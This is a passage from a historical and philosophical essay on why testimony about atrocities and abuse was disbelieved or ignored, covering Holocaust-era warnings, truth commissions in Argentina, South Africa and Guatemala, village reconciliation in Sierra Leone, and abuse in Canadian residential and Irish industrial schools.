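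Some conditions do make people less reliable, and giving their word less weight is not a credibility deficit when the evidence justifies it. Gareth Owen and colleagues found in 2008 that about 60 per cent of patients newly admitted to a London psychiatric hospital lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. In a follow-up study, 83 per cent of those who regained capacity approved of the decisions others had made for them. Their testimony supports sometimes overruling patients, though some may have hesitated to criticise the hospital that was treating them.

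By the same figures, about 40 per cent could decide for themselves on admission, and many of the others recovered the ability. Capacity also depends on the decision. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are poisoning him may still be right about the pain in his chest, or about a nurse who hit him.

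## 1915–1961: atrocity reports and disbelief during the Holocaust

In December 1914, four months after the German army invaded Belgium, the British government asked James Bryce to lead a committee investigating how German soldiers had treated civilians there. Bryce was a historian and former ambassador to Washington who had studied in Germany, and he said he hoped to clear the German army. Instead, his committee reported on 12 May 1915 that German troops had systematically massacred Belgian civilians. British officials circulated the report in about thirty languages.

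The committee's main findings were right, but some of the witnesses had made things up. Lawyers had taken about 1,200 unsworn statements, mostly from Belgian refugees, and the committee questioned none of the witnesses itself. It printed some 500 statements, including dubious stories of a mass rape in central Liège and of a marching soldier who speared a child on his bayonet. The historian Jeff Lipkes later scored the statements for plausibility on a scale where five was the most plausible. Statements about the town of Aarschot averaged 4.73 from civilians and 2.4 from Belgian soldiers. The committee also missed most of the killing. It recorded ten deaths at Aarschot, where German troops murdered 169 civilians.

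Between the wars, critics attacked the report as propaganda, and many people came to think that the Germans had committed no atrocities in Belgium. Wallis (2010), in *The Vagaries of British Compassion*, adds another reason for this disbelief. In 1919 troops under a British general killed at least 379 people in an unarmed crowd at Amritsar, India, and in 1920 British forces in Ireland burned houses and shot civilians in reprisal for attacks on the police. Critics in Britain compared both with German conduct in Belgium, which made talk of German crimes embarrassing.

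### The Bund report and the Riegner telegram

The Bund was a Jewish socialist party that continued to work underground in German-occupied Poland. In May 1942 its leaders in Warsaw smuggled a report to London that listed massacres by place, described vans in which the Germans gassed Jews at Chełmno, and put the dead at 700,000. Szmul Zygielbojm, who represented the Bund on the Polish exiles' National Council, took it to the press and the BBC. The Bund wanted the Allies to threaten reprisals against Germans living in their countries, and they did not. By the end of June newspapers in several countries were reporting a million Jewish dead. But American editors remembered false atrocity stories from the previous war and seldom put such news on the front page, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *What Did the World Know?*

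The next warning came from Eduard Schulte, a German who managed a mining company and secretly opposed the Nazis. In late July he travelled to Switzerland with news of a plan to murder Europe's Jews. The news reached Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva, who had lost his post at a Berlin court in 1933 because he was Jewish. On 8 August Riegner asked the American and British consulates to pass on a message that Hitler's headquarters was considering killing three and a half to four million Jews that autumn, perhaps with prussic acid. He added that he could not vouch for the details. By then the Germans had already been killing Jews in large numbers for more than a year.

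Teaching American History's *First News of the Final Solution* reprints what the American diplomats wrote. Howard Elting, the vice-consul, told Riegner the story seemed fantastic. Riegner said it had struck him the same way, but that the mass deportations since July made it conceivable. Elting considered Riegner "serious and balanced" and advised forwarding the message. Leland Harrison, the senior American diplomat in Switzerland, told Washington that it looked like a "war rumor inspired by fear", though he knew the informant was said to have highly placed German connections.

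The State Department agreed with Harrison and did not deliver the message to Rabbi Stephen Wise, the American Jewish leader Riegner meant it for. British officials worried about "embarrassing repercussions" but gave their copy to Samuel Silverman, a member of Parliament, who sent it to Wise. It arrived three weeks late. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Riegner Telegram* reports that Sumner Welles, the under-secretary of state, then asked Wise to keep quiet while he made inquiries. Welles consulted diplomats, the Red Cross and the Vatican, and told Wise on 24 November that his fears were justified. Wise then announced that the Germans had killed two million Jews. He also said that they were turning corpses into soap and fertiliser, which was untrue and resembled a notorious false story from the First World War.

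Jewish communities in many countries held a day of mourning. On 17 December the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and nine governments-in-exile condemned the extermination of the Jews and promised to punish those responsible, but did not promise to rescue anyone.

### Jan Karski

Jan Karski, a Catholic courier for the Polish resistance, had reached London that November. Two Jewish leaders in Warsaw, one of them Leon Feiner of the Bund, had insisted that he see what was happening to Jews, because an eyewitness would be more convincing. They needed an outsider to vouch for them, much as escaped slaves had needed white sponsors. Karski went into the Warsaw ghetto twice. Then, wearing a police uniform, he entered a camp where guards were forcing 120 or more people into each freight car. He thought the camp was Belzec, where the Germans had gas chambers, and *The "Myth" and Reality of Rescue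 from the Holocaust* (2000) repeats this. PBS's *Against Mind and Heart* identifies it as the transit camp at Izbica. Karski probably did misidentify the camp, but that is no reason to doubt his account of what happened there.

In February 1943 Karski briefed Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary. Eden steered the conversation to Polish–Soviet relations and would not let him see Winston Churchill. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britain & the Holocaust*, Eden cut every reference to the murder of Jews from his account of Karski's visit. He can hardly have thought Karski's report false, since he had announced the extermination to Parliament two months earlier.

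That summer in Washington, Karski met Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the Supreme Court. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing* quotes Karski's later recollection. Frankfurter listened, then said he could not believe him. The Polish ambassador protested that Karski was on an official mission. Frankfurter replied that he was not calling Karski a liar, only saying "that I cannot believe him". Karski attributed such reactions to facts "beyond the human imagination" rather than to ill will.

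He also met President Roosevelt and came away thinking he had failed. John Pehle, the first director of the War Refugee Board, later said the meeting had changed the president's understanding. If Pehle was right, Roosevelt still took about half a year to act, creating the board in January 1944 to rescue victims of the Nazis.

### The Vrba–Wetzler report

Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler were Slovak Jews who had survived almost two years in Auschwitz, partly by working as clerks. In April 1944 they hid for three days in a pile of planks outside the inner fence, until the guards gave up searching, and then walked to Slovakia. Oscar Krasnansky, a Jewish leader there, took their accounts separately and then combined them. The report was ready by 26 April. It described the gas chambers, with sketches, and listed trainloads of prisoners by origin and size. The two men put the dead at about 1,765,000.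 Their figure was much too high, since historians now estimate that about 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz over its whole existence, but they were right that most Jews who arrived there were killed in the gas chambers.

They wanted above all to warn the Jews of Hungary, which Germany had occupied in March. Rudolf Kastner, a Zionist leader in Budapest, had the report about two weeks before the first mass deportations on 15 May, but did not publicise it. He was bargaining with the SS for Jewish lives, and other Jewish leaders feared a panic. Samu Stern, the head of the Jewish council, suggested that two rash young men might have imagined what was in the report. György Klein, a teenager who worked for the council, read it and believed it at once. When he told his relatives and friends, the young ones mostly believed him and planned to escape, but the older ones, who had families and property,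 did not, and his uncle was furious.

Hungary's head of state, Miklós Horthy, told a Protestant bishop in May that the deportees were going to Germany as workers, and that their families went along to stay together. He grew angry when the bishop insisted that Jews were being mistreated. By early June he had the report, and he complained to his prime minister about brutality but let the trains continue. Then a copy of the report reached Switzerland, where newspapers ran 383 articles about Auschwitz. The pope, the king of Sweden and the American government sent Horthy warnings, and in early July he halted the deportations. By then the Germans and their Hungarian helpers had deported 437,402 people. Most of the Jews in Budapest survived the war, though Hungarian fascists killed many after deposing Horthy in October.

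No other report from this period had such a clear effect. Facts from two escaped prisoners led others to put pressure on the Hungarian government, and the deportations stopped. Horthy also believed that Germany was about to lose the war, and he might have ignored the same warnings a year earlier. But William Rubinstein's claim in *The Myth of Rescue* (1997) that the Allies could not have saved any Jew looks too strong, given what happened in Budapest.

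The Allies themselves did much less with the report. The War Refugee Board's representative in Switzerland cabled a summary to Washington in June but did not post the full text until October. In July the British Foreign Office (1944) telegraphed Moscow to ask for another public declaration. That month John McCloy, the US assistant secretary of war, ordered his staff to "kill" a proposal to bomb railway lines to Auschwitz. Pehle, shocked by the full text, asked him in November to bomb the camp, and McCloy refused again. Historians still disagree about how many people bombing would have saved. The War Refugee Board published the report in late November. JTA's *War Refugee Board Releases Report on Extermination of Millions of Jews* records that the Board conceded civilised people would "find it difficult to believe" the atrocities but said governments had evidence of them.

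### What Americans believed

On 3 December 1944 the pollster George Gallup published an article headed *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true*, with the subheading "Public guess on victims too small". Over five million Jews were dead by then, but *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* (Greene and Newport, 2018) reports that fewer than a quarter of those who answered thought the Germans had murdered more than a million people in concentration camps, and 36 per cent thought the number was 100,000 or fewer.

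The novelist Arthur Koestler, who had prepared Karski's story for the BBC, wrote in January 1944 that nine out of ten Americans thought the atrocities were propaganda lies. Gallup's result suggests that he exaggerated. By the end of that year, most Americans believed the witnesses about what was happening but had not grasped its scale. Even people who had seen other German crimes were not prepared for the camps. According to PBS's *Disbelief of Atrocities*, many American soldiers who freed Buchenwald and Dachau in April 1945 would not have believed in organised mass murder without seeing the evidence.

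### Why the warnings achieved so little

Some officials discounted reports because Jews had made them. In August 1943 Roger Allen of the British Foreign Office doubted stories of gas chambers partly because they "tended to come from Jewish sources". A year later another official found the contents of the Vrba–Wetzler report dreadful, but wrote that one had to allow for "usual Jewish exaggeration". The American army magazine *Yank* asked for a "less Jewish account". These are credibility deficits of the kind Fricker describes. William Cavendish-Bentinck, the head of British intelligence's coordinating committee, thought both Poles and Jews were exaggerating. He did not have to rely on either group's reports, because he had access to decoded German police messages that mentioned the killings.

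Prejudice against Jewish witnesses is a weaker explanation for disbelief when the messenger was a German businessman or a Polish Catholic. Memories of false atrocity stories from the First World War could make people doubt any messenger, and they did make editors cautious. But Wallis points out that the British public believed reports of atrocities in Abyssinia, Spain and China during the 1930s, long after Bryce's report had lost its reputation. If people had simply learned to distrust atrocity stories, they should have doubted those too. Wallis concludes that Britons understood what was happening to Jews but placed them low in a "hierarchy of compassion". If he is right, indifference explains the British response better than disbelief.

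Reactions among Jews are the best evidence that some people could not take the facts in. Czesław Mordowicz escaped from Auschwitz a few weeks after Vrba, but the Gestapo caught him and put him on a train back. He told the other prisoners in the car what awaited them and urged them to jump. They shouted for the guards and beat him badly. They had no prejudice against Jews and every reason to want accurate information, but what he told them was unbearable and they still had hope. The Dutch theologian W. A. Visser 't Hooft, who had at first dismissed such reports, described people living "in a twilight between knowing and not knowing" because they could not face what the facts would require of them.

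Others believed the reports but did not want to act. British officials feared what the public might demand. Richard Law, a Foreign Office minister, said in November 1942 that the government would be in an "appalling position" if the stories proved true and it had done nothing. After the publisher Victor Gollancz issued a pamphlet calling for rescue, people wrote to the government offering homes to Jewish children, and the Foreign Office agreed to leave most of the letters unread. British and American officials met in Bermuda in April 1943 to discuss refugees but achieved almost nothing.

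American opinion had shown a similar gap before the war. In November 1938, 94 per cent of Americans told Gallup they disapproved of how the Nazis treated Jews, but 72 per cent opposed letting more Jewish exiles in. By April 1944, 70 per cent supported temporary refuge for people the Nazis had persecuted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Did Gallup Omit Its Own Holocaust Poll?* Roosevelt admitted only about a thousand refugees that summer, so the public was probably more willing than the government to take them in.

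The response to the Holocaust in London and Washington differed from the moral blind spot that slavery produced, because hardly anyone there thought mass murder was acceptable. People were wrong about the facts, or knew them and did little. If there was a moral blind spot, it more likely concerned refugees. Many decent people saw nothing seriously wrong with turning them away, though Jews who had tried to leave Germany could have told them what a refusal meant.

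### The Eichmann trial

Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations from Hungary and much of the rest of Europe, went on trial in Jerusalem in April 1961. At the main Nuremberg trial in 1945 and 1946, the Allied prosecutors had relied mostly on captured German documents and called only a few Jewish witnesses. Gideon Hausner, the Israeli prosecutor, could probably have convicted Eichmann mostly with documents too, but he called about a hundred survivors because he wanted the public to hear what had happened. Many of them had never seen Eichmann, and the judges complained more than once that the testimony had strayed from the charges. Israelis followed the trial on the radio, and television stations abroad showed recordings. The court sentenced Eichmann to death that December.

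Many survivors kept silent before the Eichmann trial in 1961, but a great many did not. Jewish historical commissions in Poland took thousands of statements in the first years after the war. In 1946 the psychologist David Boder recorded interviews with more than a hundred displaced people, most of them Jewish survivors. Primo Levi's memoir of Auschwitz came out in Italy in 1947 in an edition of 2,500 copies, after a leading publisher had turned it down. Survivors also testified in a libel case in the mid-1950s, during which Israelis argued bitterly about Kastner's silence. Historians such as Hasia Diner and David Cesarani have therefore called the common claim that survivors kept silent a myth. Much of the early testimony was in Yiddish, Polish or Hungarian, and its audience was largely other survivors. The Eichmann trial gave survivors a far larger audience, and in later decades their memoirs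 carried such authority that a few people fabricated them.

The Eichmann trial also let survivors explain why they had not fought back, a question Israelis often asked and one that had kept some survivors quiet. The prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, put it to several witnesses. After Moshe Beisky described some 15,000 prisoners in a camp at Płaszów watching guards hang a boy, Hausner asked why they had not attacked the guards, whom they far outnumbered. Beisky said that he could not convey the terror they had felt, and that people had still hoped to live. He added that Polish prisoners in a nearby camp had homes to run to, but a Jew who got past the fence had nowhere to go.

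## From 1983: truth commissions

A truth commission is a temporary official body that collects testimony about past abuses and reports on their pattern. It cannot convict anyone, and unlike the court that tried Eichmann, it has no charges for survivors' testimony to stray from. Governments usually create one after a dictatorship has fallen or a war has ended, so its work can't show whether listening earlier would have stopped the abuse, but it may show whether bystanders change their minds once victims speak.

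### How a commission works

A commission starts with a mandate, a law or decree that fixes which years and abuses it will examine and what powers it has. *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), a guide from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), draws on more than 30 commissions and suggests that a commission work for 18 to 30 months. Unlike Leopold's Congo commission, a modern commission should be free of government control, though the government often appoints its members and pays part of the cost.

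Statement-takers then interview victims and witnesses, usually one at a time and in private. A typical commission collects between 7,000 and 20,000 statements. Staff code them for a database so that researchers can count abuses by place, date and type. Investigators don't have time to examine every case, so they pick representative ones and compare the statements with official files, graves and the places where witnesses say the events happened. Some commissions make general findings if a claim is more likely true than not, but require stronger evidence before they name a perpetrator. They should also let the accused person reply before naming them.

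The result describes a pattern but leaves most individual cases unsolved. A mother who gives a statement hoping to learn where her son is buried may find out only how the army usually disposed of bodies.

Many commissions also hold public hearings, often broadcast on radio or television so that the whole country can hear victims directly. Testifying can be hard on victims. In Ghana, one had a heart attack and died while giving evidence on television, and the commission began checking witnesses' blood pressure before they testified. A commission's final report sets out findings and recommends reforms, payments to victims and, in most cases, prosecutions, but governments can usually ignore the recommendations.

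### Argentina

Argentina's armed forces seized power in March 1976 and began kidnapping people they considered subversive, while denying that they held them captive. In December 1983, during his first week in office, the elected president Raúl Alfonsín set up the National Commission on the Disappeared (CONADEP), led by the novelist Ernesto Sábato. In nine months it took more than 7,000 statements, about 1,500 of them from survivors, according to *Truth Commission*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace.

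The last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, had ordered the destruction of files that could have proved who gave the orders, so the commissioners had to check statements in other ways. Memoria Abierta, an Argentine human rights alliance, describes how they travelled around the country to visit the places where the abuses had happened. Guards had blindfolded many of the prisoners, but some could still recognise a building by a staircase or a sound.

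CONADEP's *Recommendations of the National Commission*, the conclusions of its 1984 report, rejected the junta's claims that it was fighting terrorists and that any abuses were isolated excesses. The commission counted about 340 secret detention centres, where torture was routine, and 8,960 people still missing. Other prisoners had seen about 1,300 of the missing alive in the centres. Some of those supposedly killed in combat were prisoners whom soldiers had taken from the centres and killed in staged gunfights. The junta had also claimed that its enemies had 15,000 people trained to kill, but its own military courts had sentenced only about 350. Thousands of victims had no link to terrorism. Some were students or union members, and others were targeted because their names were in a suspect's address book.

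In the report's prologue, Sábato recalled that when people vanished, others murmured that there must be a reason. They took the kidnapping as evidence against the victim, which made it hard for the victim's family to get a fair hearing. The officers who destroyed the files obviously knew what was in them, so the commission could correct only the public's mistaken beliefs. The commission held no public hearings, but Alfonsín authorised a two-hour television documentary about its work. The armed forces rejected the report, but its evidence helped convict five junta leaders in 1985. Laws passed soon afterwards halted most other trials until Congress annulled those laws in 2003, and by 2010 the new trials had produced just over fifty convictions.

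### South Africa

South Africa's parliament created its Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1995, a year after the end of apartheid, the system of enforced racial separation. Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired it. Its mandate covered killing, abduction, torture and severe ill-treatment between 1960 and 1994. About 21,000 people gave statements, and roughly one in ten of them testified at public hearings. The hearings began in April 1996, and many South Africans followed them on radio and television.

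The commission could also grant amnesty, a power that no other fully functioning truth commission had clearly held when OHCHR published its guide. Perpetrators had to apply, show that they had acted for political reasons and disclose everything they had done. In return, they escaped prosecution and lawsuits. Perpetrators who did not expect to be tried had little reason to confess.

It did produce information that victims could not have supplied. In 1989 Dirk Coetzee, a former police captain, told a newspaper that he had commanded a death squad from Vlakplaas, a farm near Pretoria. A judge investigating for the government did not believe him. Coetzee later described to the commission how in 1981 his men had murdered Griffiths Mxenge, a lawyer who defended opponents of apartheid. Other policemen confessed to similar killings, and it became very hard to deny that the squads had existed. In such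 cases the families had often known whom to blame but not what had happened.

Some families did not want the truth in exchange for amnesty. Mxenge's brother joined the families of two other murdered men, Steve Biko and Fabian Ribeiro, in asking the Constitutional Court to strike down the amnesty. They argued that it took away their right to have a court decide their claims. In July 1996 the court ruled against them. It accepted that the loss to families was severe, but reasoned that without amnesty the killers would keep quiet, and most families would get neither the truth nor a conviction. Coetzee received amnesty the next year over the Mxenge family's objections.

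More than 7,000 people applied for amnesty, and fewer than one in five received it. The commission refused the policemen involved in Biko's death. But few of those it refused faced trial, so perpetrators who had lied or stayed away were often no worse off than those who confessed. In January 2025, 25 families and survivors sued the government, alleging that politicians had blocked prosecutions. That year President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a judicial inquiry into the allegation.

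### Guatemala

Guatemala's government and guerrillas agreed to a commission in 1994, before their 36-year war ended, but forbade it to name individuals. Hernández Pico (1999), in *Memory of Silence*, explains that El Salvador's commission had just named perpetrators, which alarmed both sides. Testifying was dangerous. The Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements, records that Juan Gerardi, a Catholic bishop, was murdered in April 1998, two days after releasing a parallel report on the atrocities.

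Guatemala's truth commission interviewed about 11,000 people, according to USIP's *Truth Commission* (1997). It also used declassified American documents. Peace Accords Matrix's *Truth or Reconciliation Mechanism* reports that the commission counted 42,275 victims and 626 mass killings. State forces and their allies committed 93 per cent of the violations, and 83 per cent of the victims it could identify were Mayan.

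Guatemala's truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared, though it had documented only about 30,000 executions and disappearances. It based the estimate partly on a comparison of its list of the dead with lists from two other projects. The fewer names independent lists share, the more victims are probably missing from all of them. For example, two lists of 1,000 and 500 names with 100 in common suggest a total of about 5,000. The method partly accounts for people about whom nobody testified, but its estimate will be too low if the same frightened families avoided every interviewer.

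The report contradicted years of official denials that the state had tortured, kidnapped and executed thousands of civilians, as Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Role in Genocide in Guatemala* notes. The commission concluded that the state had knowingly exaggerated the guerrilla threat to justify its crimes, and that its agents had committed acts of genocide against Mayan groups in four regions. According to The Nation's *Reckoning in Guatemala*, people had expected the commission to blame the army but not to find genocide.

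Hernández Pico was at Guatemala's National Theatre when the commission presented its findings in February 1999. He wrote that the audience already knew about the brutality from rumours, private investigations and books, but had never heard anyone state it publicly and with authority. The audience included activists and victims' relatives, so they were not typical bystanders. Two weeks later, newspaper columnists were calling the report biased and asking why it had not examined an earlier left-wing government.

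Victims nevertheless used the report for more than twenty years in trials, reparations claims and searches for the disappeared (Impunity Watch, 2020). In 2013 a Guatemalan court convicted the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide, but the country's highest court overturned the verdict ten days later.

### What white South Africans came to believe

The best evidence about bystanders comes from the political scientist James Gibson, who surveyed about 3,700 South Africans face to face in 2001. He found that people of all races largely accepted the commission's account of the past, and that it had contributed to reconciliation. According to a review of his book in The Christian Century, his explanation was that the commission had documented atrocities by the liberation movements as well as by the state, which made people on each side less certain of their own innocence.

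Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) point out in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* that, in Gibson's results, white people who accepted the commission's account had warmer attitudes to other races, but Black people who accepted it did not. The link also seemed stronger among people who knew less about the violence beforehand. This would make sense if many white people learned something new from the hearings, while Black people heard what they already knew. But Gibson surveyed people only once, so he could not establish whether the acceptance or the warmer attitudes came first. Perhaps white people who were already friendlier to Black people found the commission easier to believe.

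The same survey contained less encouraging answers. Mail & Guardian's *Rainbow nation or Tower of Babel?* (2001) reports that 76 per cent of Black respondents approved of the commission's work, against 37 per cent of white ones. Most respondents of every race called apartheid as practised a crime against humanity, but half of the white respondents and 36 per cent of the Black ones said its ideas had been basically good despite the abuses. Gibson and his co-author thought these people probably liked the idea of separate development, not of racial hierarchy.

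The share of South Africans who called apartheid a crime against humanity then fell from 86.5 per cent in 2003 to 76.4 per cent in 2013, according to a regular national survey cited in History News Network's *Fewer South Africans believe Apartheid was a crime against humanity*. BusinessTech's *Half of SA whites say apartheid not a crime against humanity* (2014) reports that 53 per cent of white respondents agreed that it was, against 80 per cent of Black respondents. *Looking Back* (2022) recounts that F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, told an interviewer in 2020 that he did not fully agree, though he apologised profusely for the harm.

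The commission's final report condemned apartheid but acknowledged that "there are those who sincerely believed differently" (quoted in Daily Maverick, 2013). If some supporters were sincere, apartheid was a moral blind spot for them. The hearings seem to have done more to correct white people's beliefs about torture and murder than their beliefs about segregation.

The Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani blamed the commission's mandate. The commission counted people as victims if they had been killed, tortured or badly mistreated, but it did not count the millions of Black people whom officials had forced from their homes or jailed for lacking the right papers. White listeners could be horrified by Coetzee and still think well of the system that he had served and they had benefited from. The witnesses were in the position of Medina's informants, because the mandate determined in advance which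 of their injuries mattered.

### Whom commissions serve

Mamdani's complaint is part of a wider suspicion that commissions mainly help new governments. A commission is cheaper than a long series of trials, offends fewer military leaders and lets a president say that the country has dealt with its past. *The Truth Commissions and Reports*, an article on Guatemala, makes a related objection to the experts who choose and edit the testimony. Their official position lends authority to whatever account they produce.

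Comparisons between countries give the sceptics some support. In 2010 the political scientists Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter published a study of countries that had moved away from authoritarian rule since 1970. They found that truth commissions alone were associated with worse records on human rights and democracy, while commissions combined with trials and amnesties were associated with better ones. This does not prove that commissions do harm, because a government may choose a commission alone when the old regime's soldiers are too strong to prosecute, and those soldiers may also be why abuses continue.

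State commissions sometimes find against the state. In March 2025 South Korea's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held the government responsible for a foreign adoption programme in which agencies had falsified records, such as by listing children with living parents as orphans. But when the commission suspended the inquiry in April, it had recognised only 56 of the 367 applicants as victims. Its members could not agree on whether many of the others had enough documents to prove their cases. The need for documents put adoptees at a disadvantage if their complaint was that an agency had falsified their papers.

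Michael Ignatieff, a historian and later a Canadian politician, thought that a commission could at most reduce the number of lies people can tell in public unchallenged. Argentina and Guatemala fit this description fairly well. Gibson's survey suggests that South Africa's hearings also changed what some bystanders believed, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the hearings changed the official record.

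### Village reconciliation in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's civil war killed more than 50,000 people between 1991 and 2002, and many of the killers came from the same villages as their victims. The national truth commission heard over 7,000 statements but reached few people in the countryside, so a local charity called Fambul Tok ("family talk" in Krio) began holding village ceremonies.

Cilliers and colleagues ran a randomised trial of these ceremonies, which avoids the doubt about cause and effect in Gibson's survey. They matched 100 sections, each a cluster of up to ten villages, into pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to take part. After months of preparation, the chosen sections held a two-day bonfire ceremony. Victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody was punished or given money. The team then interviewed people in 200 villages,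 some of them 31 months after the ceremony, and published the results in *Science* as *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being* (2016).

People in the villages that took part were more forgiving of perpetrators. According to J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary based on 2,383 interviews, their trust in former fighters was 22 per cent higher than in the comparison villages. They had more friends and people they could turn to for help, and more of them joined parents' associations and women's groups. But their mental health was worse. Eleven per cent showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder, against 8 per cent in the comparison villages. Depression was 47 per cent more common and anxiety 37 per cent more common. Both the benefits and the harm lasted nearly three years.

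Fambul Tok also set up women's groups and, in some places, shared farms, but Cilliers and colleagues argue that the ceremonies caused most of the effects. They suggest that reliving the war in one short, intense session brought back painful memories without giving people time to get used to them. Hearing other people's stories can also be traumatic.

The trial found no significant change in how much people blamed former fighters. The villagers forgave more, but apparently not because they had learned that the fighters had done wrong, which most of them must have known since the war. A ceremony like this can repair relations between neighbours even where there is no moral blind spot to correct.

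### The right to be known

Lucas Baba Sikwepere lost his sight when a policeman shot him in the face under apartheid. After testifying to South Africa's truth commission, he said it felt as though he had "got [his] sight back by coming here and telling you the story". The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2022), in *Epistemic Reparations and the Right to Be Known*, takes this as evidence that victims want other people to listen and understand what happened to them, and that this is distinct from wanting compensation, punishment or even a public record.

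The United Nations recognises a right to know, which obliges states to find out and publish the truth about grave abuses. Lackey points out that a state with good enough documents or film could meet this obligation without talking to a single victim. She argues that victims also have a right to be known, that is, to give others knowledge of their own experience, and that this right obliges other people to listen. Her example is Chicago, where police tortured more than 120 people, most of them Black. In 2015 the city agreed to a formal apology, a memorial and school lessons about the torture, all of which the mayor could have arranged without meeting any of the victims.

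Lackey also thinks it matters where the knowledge comes from. A survivor can answer questions and correct mistakes, and a relative can usually do so better than a stranger. Listening to the survivor also restores her standing as someone others treat as a source of knowledge. Lackey thinks a person can lose that standing without anyone calling her a liar. If hearers regard a group as less than human, it never occurs to them to rate its members' credibility at all, even as low.

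Lackey answers two objections. The first is that some victims want to be left alone, and she replies that they can waive this right as they can others. The second is that nobody could listen to every victim of injustice. She compares the duty to listen to charity, where people must give something but may choose to whom. This leaves out any victim whom nobody chooses. A state commission can help because it has the staff to hear anyone who comes forward.

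Her argument does not require testimony to heal the witness or change the listener's mind, so the Sierra Leone results do not refute it. But they do give people a good reason to decline to testify, and they give commissions a reason to warn them of the risk. Private interviews like Guatemala's satisfy the right less fully than public hearings, because the country learned mostly totals and patterns. Gerardi's murder, however, shows why witnesses there needed secrecy. Canada's commission on its residential schools later let survivors choose whether to give their statements in private or in public.

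## From 1989: survivors of abuse in churches and residential schools

In December 1975, boys at the Mount Cashel orphanage in St John's, Newfoundland, told police that male staff were beating and sexually abusing them. The men belonged to the Christian Brothers, a Catholic teaching congregation founded in Ireland. Two of them admitted the abuse. The chief of police stopped the investigation and had a detective remove the sexual details from his report. The two Brothers left the province, and the police charged nobody. In 1989 Shane Earle, a former resident, told his story to a newspaper. The province set up a public inquiry, and Canadians watched on television as former residents described what they had told the police in 1975.

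In other Canadian institutions, and in Ireland and Australia, survivors whom the public was hearing for the first time had also often complained as children, or their parents had complained for them.

### Peter Bryce's warnings

For more than a century, the Canadian government paid churches to run boarding schools meant to separate Indigenous children from their families and culture. About 150,000 children attended, according to *Indian Affairs interfered with police investigations of residential school abuse* (APTN National News).

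In the spring of 1907 Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer for Indian Affairs, inspected 35 residential schools on the prairies. He left a questionnaire with each principal, and fifteen schools sent back figures. Of the 1,537 pupils those fifteen had admitted over about fourteen years, 24 per cent had died, nearly always from tuberculosis. At the File Hills school, 69 per cent of 31 former pupils had died. Staff kept double windows on the buildings for seven months of the year to save fuel, and sick and healthy children breathed the same air all night. Bryce noted that principals, teachers and even doctors tended to play down the danger.

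The public could read about Bryce's findings, which the *Ottawa Citizen* put on its front page on 15 November 1907 (Fonseca, *Canadian Residential Schools*, 2007). Bryce examined more children in 1909, and his second report circulated among medical, school and church officials with little result, according to FNESC's teaching materials, *Indian Residential Schools & Reconciliation* (2015).

After leaving the civil service, whose oath of secrecy had bound him, Bryce described what had happened to his advice in a pamphlet, *The Story of a National Crime* (Bryce, 1922). According to the pamphlet, the department never published the recommendations in his 1907 report. Duncan Campbell Scott, a senior official, opposed his later recommendations and kept them off the agenda of a national tuberculosis conference in 1910 by promising to act on them. Nine months later nothing had happened, and Bryce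 wrote to the minister that Scott was "counting upon the ignorance and indifference of the public". Scott became head of the department in 1913 and stopped using Bryce's services. When Bryce asked for figures on deaths in 1918, the department, which was paying 287 medical officers at the time, answered that it had no information on the causes.

The pamphlet is also a complaint about Bryce's career. The government had passed him over for promotion and then retired him, and he wanted his post back. He misremembered the File Hills figure as 75 per cent. Children were also being infected outside the schools, since in 1909 he had found tuberculosis in every child he examined who was waiting to enter one. But the main numbers came from the principals, and the government had printed them.

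Bryce's case is a poor example of testimonial injustice. He was a senior white doctor with statistics, and nobody seems to have thought he was lying. Federal spending suggests indifference instead. Ottawa's city government spent over $33,000 on tuberculosis patients in 1919, while the federal government set aside $10,000 a year for tuberculosis among an Indigenous population about the size of the city's.

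He mentioned the parents' views only in passing in his 1907 report. He listed their dislike of having their children so far from home as one reason some schools were hard to fill, and his answer was to build more schools closer to the reserves. Even a reader who believed every figure in the report would not have learned from it that many parents objected to losing their children at all.

Complaints continued after Bryce. In 1918 an official at Kamloops suspected that pupils were not getting enough nourishing food. In 1959 Sam Ross ran away from the school at Birtle, Manitoba, and told an official that he liked school "but not working like a hired hand". He had been working in the barn before and after lessons and stoking the furnace at ten at night.

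### Ireland's industrial schools

Irish courts sent poor, neglected and orphaned children to industrial schools. Catholic congregations ran the schools, and the Department of Education regulated and funded them. In May 2009 the Commission to Inquire into Child Abuse, under the judge Seán Ryan, published what became known as the Ryan Report. 1,090 people had told the commission in private about abuse at 216 institutions, according to The Irish Times' *Physical, emotional and sexual abuse was widespread in State institutions*.

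Witnesses said that they or their relatives had complained at the time to the schools, the police, the Department and parish priests. Sometimes an adult stepped in. In other cases nobody did anything, the school punished the child, or someone pressed the family to withdraw the complaint. The Department had one inspector for more than fifty schools. He gave notice of his visits and rarely spoke to the children. The Department's most senior civil servant admitted to the commission that it had shown the congregations a "very significant deference".

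At Artane in Dublin, the largest of the schools, the commission could find only one person who had written down what the boys were saying. He was the chaplain, Father Henry Moore, who reported to his archbishop in 1962. According to Industrial Memories' *Explore the Ryan Report*, a searchable edition from University College Dublin, the commission accepted that Moore had some details wrong and might not have been sympathetic to the school, but trusted him because other witnesses and documents supported much of what he said.

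One episode comes close to an experiment. In the 1940s, boys at one school belonged to a religious club where they could speak in confidence. They named Brothers who were abusing them, and the congregation removed those men. The club then closed, but while it lasted, listening to the boys exposed abusers whom nobody had otherwise caught. This supports both the third and the fourth steps, and it also shows that the Brothers' superiors could believe boys when they chose to.

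### Australia, and the years before disclosure

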